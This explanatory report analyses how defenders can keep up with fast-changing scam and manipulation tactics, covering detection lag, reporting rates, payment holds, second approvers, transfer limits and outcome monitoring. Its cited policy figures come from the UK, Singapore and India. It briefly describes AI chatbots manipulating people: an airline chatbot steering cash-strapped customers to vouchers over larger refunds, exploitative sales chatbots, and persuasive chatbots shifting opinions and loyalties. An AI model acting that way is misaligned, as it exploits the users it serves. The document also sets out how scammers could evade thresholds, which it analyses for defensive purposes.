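Suppose a new tactic appears every T days, and defenders take D days to notice, label and block it. If D is shorter than T, people are exposed to an unblocked tactic D/T of the time. For example, if a tactic appears every 90 days and defenders need 30 days to block it, people are exposed a third of the time. If D is as long as T or longer, a new tactic always appears by the time defenders block the last one, so people are exposed all the time.

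Real tactics don't arrive at regular intervals. If they arrive at random, some will overlap and leave quiet periods between them, and the exposed share becomes 1 − e^(−D/T). The table gives the exposed share for both regular and random arrivals when a defender takes 30 days.

| A new tactic appears every | Time exposed, regular arrivals | Time exposed, random arrivals | Average number of unblocked tactics |
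|---|---|---|---|
| 365 days | 8% | 8% | 0.08 |
| 90 days | 33% | 28% | 0.33 |
| 30 days | 100% | 63% | 1 |
| 10 days | 100% | 95% | 3 |

If AI makes attackers ten times faster, defenders must also become ten times faster to keep exposure the same. Against phishing emails, defenders can fall somewhat behind and still be protected most of the time. A company that removes each new campaign within half an hour, and faces one a day, is exposed 2 percent of the time. With ten new campaigns a day, it would be exposed about 20 percent of the time. Public warnings about fraud take much longer. If a bank needs three months to collect complaints, write a warning and get people to read it, a new tactic every three months would keep customers permanently exposed.

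The formula treats all exposure as equal, but an attacker who can reach more people does more harm in the same number of days. A person who telephones 50 people a day will reach 150 in three days, while a program that sends 50,000 messages a day will reach 150,000. But defenders will probably detect the program much sooner because many more people can report it, and how much sooner depends on how many do.

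### How many victims before the first report?

If each victim independently has a 5 percent chance of reporting a scam, the first report comes from the 20th victim on average (1/0.05 = 20). About half the time, someone reports by the 14th victim, but there is a 36 percent chance that none of the first 20 report and a 5 percent chance that none of the first 60 do.

An attacker can take advantage of this by dropping each tactic early. If the attacker switches tactics after every ten victims, 60 percent of the tactics will never produce a report. A human scammer who has spent weeks perfecting a script would lose too much work by dropping it so soon. An AI system might be able to switch that often if it could invent tactics as easily as it rewords messages. So far there is little sign that it can, since most methods machines have discovered for influencing people resemble old ones.

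The 5 percent assumption is realistic for phishing. In the experiment by Lain and colleagues, 6 percent of the employees who did something dangerous, such as entering a password on the fake website, reported the email immediately. At that rate, the first report would come from about the 17th victim.

But real reports arrived much sooner, because most came from people who hadn't fallen for the email. In the study by Rozema and Davis, there was roughly one report for every click. Ignoring delays, the first report would then come after about one person had clicked, compared with 20 if defenders had to rely on victims to report it. Early warning depends on people who recognize the deception and report it, so a better tactic produces more victims and also leaves fewer people to warn defenders.

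Defenders may also need more than one report. Researchers' detectors for exploitative sales chatbots did only a little better than guessing after training on 824 examples. If 400 of those examples had to come from victims, and 5 percent of victims report, the chatbots would have to exploit about 8,000 people first. Generating imitations, as Peng and colleagues did, could reduce that number a lot, but someone has to understand what made the first example manipulative before a model can imitate the right feature.

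### Why manipulation is harder to learn from than spam

Learning from user reports has worked well for defenders against email spam. People know at once that a message is spam, they mostly agree about it, and the email provider can search millions of inboxes for copies. Each of these advantages is weaker for defenders against manipulation.

The most serious difficulty is that victims may never know they were manipulated. In the race above, D includes the time it takes to notice a tactic, so defenders never block a tactic that nobody notices.

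Learning from victims' reports can even give a false sense of progress. Suppose attackers use ten tactics, and victims of seven of them usually complain while victims of the other three never do. The defender will soon block the seven. Attackers will then use the other three, and complaints will fall almost to zero, just as they would if the defense had worked. Random checks, such as interviewing people who haven't complained or examining a sample of conversations, could reveal the remaining attacks, but they cost much more than a report button.

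Even when someone complains, people may disagree about whether the complaint is right. When an employee reports a suspicious email, the company's security staff can check where the link goes. They have no comparable way to check whether a sales pitch was manipulative. The two researchers who labelled the DISARM chatbot's replies agreed only moderately. If a defender retrains its detector on disputed complaints, the detector will also learn to flag some honest persuasion.

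Those mistakes build up because defenders keep old rules. If each rule wrongly blocks one honest message in 1,000, and their mistakes are independent, 100 rules will block almost 10 percent of honest messages. The guard in the jailbreak experiment avoided most of this problem because the researchers tested it on real, harmless requests and adjusted it to refuse no more of them than before. Doing the same for manipulation would require a large collection of conversations that everyone agrees are honest.

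Defenders also need to see the messages. An employer can search its own email, but a romance fraud may begin on a dating app, continue on an encrypted messaging service and end at a bank, so none of the three companies sees all of it. When a company's own chatbot manipulates users, the company has the best records of which tactics work but the least reason to act on complaints.

People adapt to new tactics more slowly than software does. According to Rozema and Davis, once somebody reports a dangerous message, modern email systems can remove it from every inbox, even if the other recipients know nothing about it. A public warning protects only those who see it, believe it and remember it when the scammer calls. Like attackers, defenders can search for new tactics by practicing on simulated people, but they then have to teach real people what they find.

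The claim that old tactics stay blocked is much more convincing for machines than for people. The retrained Go program still beat its earliest attackers after nine rounds. People forget warnings, and every year some people open their first bank account without having heard them.

Many employers teach their staff about new tactics in a yearly course. Even if everyone remembered all of it, their latest lesson would be six months old on average. If a new tactic appeared every month, the typical employee would face about six that the course hadn't covered.

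## Which defenses work without recognizing the tactic?

An employee who hasn't heard of the latest tactics can still refuse a fraudulent payment if she follows a rule that doesn't depend on recognizing them. "Hang up and call the number on your card" is a static defense, because the rule never changes, but it doesn't rely on known tactics. It works whether the caller talks about a hacker, a refund or something new.

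Most of the fixed defenses that failed in the laboratory had to tell attacks from ordinary messages, and attackers won by finding messages that the defenses misjudged. We can't conclude from these failures that every fixed rule will fail. A rule that applies whatever the caller says is more like the AI systems that settle their plan before reading any untrusted text. To get the money, the attacker has to persuade the target to break the rule or find a route that the rule doesn't cover.

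### Checking through a separate channel

One defense that doesn't depend on recognizing the tactic is to check every request through a channel the attacker doesn't control, which excludes any phone number the caller supplies. Huffman (2026), in *AI is making financial scams harder to spot*, advises anyone who gets an unexpected request for money or a security code to verify it through a phone number or app they already trust.

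Two frauds described in the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) show why the choice of channel matters. In the first half of 2026, the police recorded 391 cases in which criminals took over someone's WhatsApp account and asked that person's contacts for money. Checking the sender would not have helped, because the message came from the friend's account. Victims typically discovered the fraud after they had paid, when they contacted the friend.

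Businesses also lost S$57.3 million in 262 cases of business email compromise, an average of about S$219,000 each. In a common version, a criminal emails a business to say that a supplier has changed its bank details. If the criminal has broken into the supplier's email account, he will also receive any reply asking for confirmation. A call to the number on last year's invoice should reach the supplier.

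An attacker who knows about this check will try to stop people from making it. In the voice-cloning scam that Huffman describes, the supposed grandchild asks the victim to keep the call secret. Scammers can also coach a victim to distrust her bank, so that she refuses to call it or ignores what it tells her.

Banks can do part of the checking themselves. Singapore's major banks have introduced app notifications that appear when they call a customer, so a call without one is suspect whatever the caller says. But the customer has to notice that the notification is missing, and a scammer can avoid the check by posing as someone who isn't from a bank. Some scam callers in Singapore already pose first as phone company or insurance staff, then transfer the victim to a fake government official.

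### Waiting periods and payment holds

Delaying a payment gives a frightened person time to calm down and gives relatives or the bank time to step in. It should help most against scams that rely on speed. More than half of UK victims paid within 30 minutes, according to *'Simply being aware is no longer sufficient protection'* (Udinmwen, 2026). A delay also makes other victims' reports more useful. If ten people have tried to pay the same account and one of them complains within the hour, their banks can still stop any payments they are holding.

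Since 30 October 2024, UK banks have been able to hold suspicious payments for up to 72 hours longer than before. Financial Institutions News' *Payment Delay Regulations to take effect on 30 October* (2024) explains that, by the end of the day after the customer's order, the bank must have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. Bank staff or software must still flag the payment as suspicious, but they don't need to identify the tactic that persuaded the customer.

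Singapore's rule, which took effect at seven major banks on 15 October 2025, relies less on judgment. The Association of Banks in Singapore describes it in *Banks to launch enhanced safeguards from 15 October 2025* (2025). If payments would take more than half the money out of an account with at least S$50,000 within 24 hours, the bank either rejects the payment that crosses the threshold and any later ones or holds them for 24 hours. The customer can cancel a held payment. Standing orders and recognized bills are exempt.

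The Reserve Bank of India's *Exploring safeguards in digital payments to curb frauds* (2026) proposes a shorter delay on many more payments. It would hold transfers of ₹10,000 (roughly $100) or more to individuals and small firms for one hour. Payments above that amount made up about 45 percent of reported fraud cases but 98.5 percent of the money lost. The rule would therefore leave small payments instant while covering nearly all the losses, at least until scammers adjusted to it.

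A scammer who knew the Indian threshold could ask for payments of ₹9,999, but would need 51 of them to steal ₹500,000. Splitting a payment within one day doesn't work against Singapore's rule, because the banks add up all withdrawals over 24 hours, but spreading it over several days might. A victim with S$100,000 could send S$49,000, wait more than a day and send S$25,000 without crossing the threshold. The remaining S$26,000 would be too small a balance for the rule to cover. This might still fail, because Singapore's banks also hold payments for other reasons and the wait gives the victim an extra day to have doubts.

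Scammers can also persuade victims to switch off the delay. The Reserve Bank of India concedes this risk with the Indian proposal, which would let customers exempt a payment or a recipient. Singapore's banks don't let customers approve transfers in advance, according to the Association of Banks in Singapore's *FAQs on banks' enhanced fraud surveillance safeguards against rapid account draining*. A customer with an urgent payment has to verify it with the bank, but a well-coached victim might still manage that.

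Scammers can also get around a hold by avoiding bank transfers. Singapore's rule doesn't apply to cash withdrawals. The Star's *Singapore scam losses fall to S$913mil in 2025* (2026) reports at least 131 cases in 2025 in which victims handed over gold bars, which are harder to trace. In 2026 scammers were also collecting cash, luxury watches, and bank cards whose PINs they had obtained. The hold covered only the last eleven weeks of 2025, so it didn't start the trend toward gold, but it gives scammers another reason to continue it.

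### Evidence that delays reduce fraud

Monthly scam losses through the UK's main instant payment system were about 21 percent lower in the year after October 2024 than in 2023, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026). Frontier Economics attributes much of the fall to the rule on refunds, which took effect on 7 October. The law on delays took effect 23 days later, and Frontier Economics did not evaluate it, so its share of the fall is unknown. A week before that law took effect, the Regulatory Policy Committee said in *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 impact assessment RPC opinion* (2024) that the government's plan for monitoring and evaluating it could be stronger.

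Singapore Police Force figures show that total scam losses fell 17.9 percent between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Cases with losses of at least S$100,000 fell 24.5 percent, compared with 14.4 percent for all cases, as one would expect if the hold was protecting large balances. The figures also differ widely by type of scam.

| Type of scam | Losses, first half of 2025 | Losses, first half of 2026 | Change |
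|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | S$30.0 million | S$9.6 million | −68% |
| Fake jobs | S$64.0 million | S$34.9 million | −45% |
| Impersonating government officials | S$132.9 million | S$90.8 million | −32% |
| Investment | S$178.9 million | S$169.8 million | −5% |
| Business email compromise | S$19.5 million | S$57.3 million | +193% |

Losses to investment scams barely fell. This fits the observation by the Payment Systems Regulator's consultants that people seldom decide to invest quickly. Someone who has trusted a fake adviser for months will probably still trust him tomorrow. But fake-job scams also take time to set up, and losses to them fell a lot. Singapore introduced many other measures over the same period, and the number of cases had already dropped 26 percent in the first half of 2025, before the hold existed. The hold may have helped, but these figures don't show that it did.

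The best measurement comes from an older American policy. In 2016, US states began letting brokers and investment advisers who suspected exploitation delay older clients' withdrawals for up to 15 to 25 days and contact a person the client had named in advance. Thirty states had such rules by 2020. *Deputizing Financial Institutions to Fight Elder Abuse* (Carlin, Umar and Yi, 2022) used the different adoption dates to compare states with and without the rules. According to Rice Business' *The Front Line Against Elder Financial Abuse*, the rules reduced reports of abuse by 15 percent of their average level.

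Reports could have fallen without any drop in abuse, because advisers were clearing up doubtful cases with a phone call. Carlin and colleagues therefore checked police data and found that financial crimes against older people had also fallen. But they couldn't separate the effect of the delays from that of the phone calls. The head of Alabama's securities division told them that contacting the trusted person settled nine out of ten cases, and that advisers halted withdrawals only as a last resort. Delays may therefore have directly caused little of the drop, though the threat of one could have deterred some thieves.

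About half of US states now have similar laws for banks. *ABA Foundation releases report on state hold laws* (ABA Banking Journal, 2025) describes a survey in which more than half of the bankers in those states had used them. This level of use shows that the laws are practical, but not how much fraud they prevent.

These delays also inconvenience honest customers. After Singapore's rule took effect, Mondo Visione (2025) carried an official reply to one customer who objected to holds on genuine transfers and another who wanted transfers to a customer's own accounts exempted. That exemption would be risky because banks can't see who owns an account at another bank, and some scammers already trick people into sending money "to themselves". UK banks have to cover any interest or charges that a delay causes. Frontier Economics found that stronger fraud controls had made some UK payments harder,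 but saw little evidence of serious wider harm.

### A second person's approval

Someone who hasn't spent weeks talking to the scammer may see the request more clearly. Another part of the Indian proposal would require people aged 70 or over and people with disabilities to have a trusted person approve transfers above ₹50,000. Replacing that person or leaving the scheme would take 24 hours, so a scammer couldn't get the victim to do either during a single call.

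This rule would stop four in five fraudulent payments if scammers could persuade only one approver in five. But a scammer may never need to speak to the approver, because the victim will make the request. If the approver is the victim's daughter and he tells her he needs the money for a new roof, she has little reason to doubt him. She would be harder to fool if the bank showed her who was receiving the money.

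The person who approves payments may also be the one stealing. Carlin and colleagues cite an official analysis of 1,051 reports of financial exploitation of older Americans, in which 36 percent involved relatives and 25 percent involved caregivers. Victims lost more to people they knew ($50,200) than to strangers ($17,000). In Ireland, banks can contact a trusted person who can't make decisions about the account. This avoids giving relatives power over payments, but it also means the trusted person can't block a fraudulent one.

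A 2025 law in Singapore lets the police order banks to suspend a victim's transfers, cash machine use and credit, even if the victim refuses to believe the police. An order lasts up to 30 days at first, and the police can extend it up to five times (NTU, 2025). People under an order can still get money for daily expenses.

Singapore's police had issued only 12 restriction orders by mid-February 2026, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026). They lifted one because the person no longer seemed likely to pay the scammer. Two ended only because they had reached the legal maximum, which suggests that some people's trust in a scammer can outlast months of official intervention. A restriction order is the strongest defense against coaching because the victim's consent no longer releases the money. But it also seriously limits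 an adult's control of her own savings, and it would be hard to justify on weak evidence.

### Limiting what one persuaded person can do

A limit on losses helps even if every attempt at persuasion succeeds. With a transfer limit of S$5,000 a day, the victim of a three-day scam can lose at most S$15,000. The same limit offers much less protection against romance fraud, since a victim who pays every day for three months could lose S$450,000.

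Customers can also set limits before anyone pressures them. The Monetary Authority of Singapore's *Written Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Questions On The Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) recommends MoneyLock, which lets customers set aside savings that nobody can access digitally. A scammer who knows about it has to persuade the victim to get the money some other way, which takes longer and may involve contact with bank staff. But the cautious customers who sign up may not be the ones who need it most.

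Limits on the receiving account don't depend on the victim. The Reserve Bank of India suggests capping what an ordinary account can receive at ₹2.5 million a year unless the bank has reviewed the customer's need for more. A gang would need at least 40 capped accounts to collect ₹100 million a year. It could recruit more people to lend their accounts, but coaching the victim wouldn't raise the cap.

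Refunds limit the damage after a scam has succeeded. The share of UK scam losses that banks refunded rose from 54 to 65 percent under the 2024 rule, which covers up to £85,000 per claim. Because the receiving bank pays half, it also has a reason to keep scammers from opening accounts. The rule doesn't cover payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, and Frontier Economics thinks some fraud may have moved to payments outside the rule.

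### Monitoring outcomes instead of messages

Outcome monitoring means checking for the results of manipulation, whatever caused them. The airline chatbot, for example, pushed vouchers on customers who could have had a larger refund. A regulator could count how many customers who were short of money ended up with the voucher, instead of judging whether each reply was manipulative. If that number rose sharply after the airline changed its chatbot, the regulator would have grounds to investigate, even without identifying the tactic.

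Banks can do something similar by tracing payments. In a trial in Singapore, the police gave banks details of accounts linked to scams. For each account the police shared, the banks found at least one more that nobody had reported. This partly makes up for victims who never complain, because one victim's report can expose an account that other victims are also paying.

Outcomes are often ambiguous. A customer who empties her account may be buying a house, and the Monetary Authority of Singapore says that a substantial number of the payments banks flag turn out to be legitimate. Outcomes can also appear late. Frontier Economics couldn't assess how the UK refund rule affected long-running scams because many victims hadn't yet realized they had lost money.

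An attacker who knows which outcomes a defender is watching can try to keep them within the normal range, for example by stealing less from each victim. The same problem affects attempts to detect steering from behavior logs. But the monitoring still has some value, because an attacker who has to steal less to stay hidden does less damage.

### Slowing the attacker's learning

Any of these rules will last longer if attackers learn less from testing it. The most direct way to do this is to limit attempts. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, cutting an attacker from 100 attempts to five lowers the chance of at least one success from about 63 percent to about 5 percent.

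The limit has to apply to the attacker as well as the target, because a scammer who fails with one customer can try another. Singapore now allows each person at most ten SIM cards on monthly contracts, and its police disrupted 47,500 phone lines linked to scams in the first half of 2026. Both measures make it more expensive for scammers to keep trying.

Defenders can also reveal less about why an attempt failed. This is difficult for banks because honest customers need an explanation. Linklaters' *UK plans to slow down payments where fraud is suspected* describes draft rules that would require banks to tell customers why they had delayed a payment and what would release it. A coached victim may read that message to the scammer. If the bank explains that the recipient's account is too new, the scammer can supply an older one.

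Saying too little also causes problems. Scoop's *Fraud Check Delays Well Worth The Inconvenience, Says Banking Ombudsman* describes a New Zealand case in which a bank refused to send $500,000 that a customer wanted to spend on gold. The customer complained that the delay had made the gold more expensive. The ombudsman's office found that the bank was entitled to check for fraud first, but the customer accepted $1,500 from the bank for the way it had explained the delays. Where the law allows, a bank could tell the customer what to do next without naming the feature that triggered the hold.

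### When there is no payment to stop

A bank can slow, cap or refuse a transfer without knowing what the customer believes, because the money has to leave an account. People can change their minds about a new railway or their government without going through anybody, so there is no transaction to hold for 24 hours, and nobody has the right to approve their opinions. Waiting might not undo the change anyway, since part of the shift in the British experiments on AI persuasion lasted at least a month.

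Checking claims through a separate channel still helps a little. A voter can look up a chatbot's claims in a source the chatbot didn't choose, but the chatbot makes claims faster than the voter can check them.

Outcome monitoring is more promising. An auditor could randomly assign volunteers to talk to a chatbot or not, then compare the two groups' opinions, as researchers already do in experiments. This would show how much the chatbot changes people's opinions, even if it uses a tactic nobody has listed. It wouldn't show whether the chatbot manipulated them or gave them good reasons, and a changed opinion, unlike stolen savings, may be an improvement.

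A person convinced by a chatbot may later try to change her will, donate her savings or give a stranger access to her employer's files, and a waiting period or second signature could help at that point. A gradual shift in loyalty is harder to guard against, because someone who comes to trust a companion chatbot more than her friends may do nothing on any particular day that a rule could stop, and she may no longer ask those friends for a second opinion.
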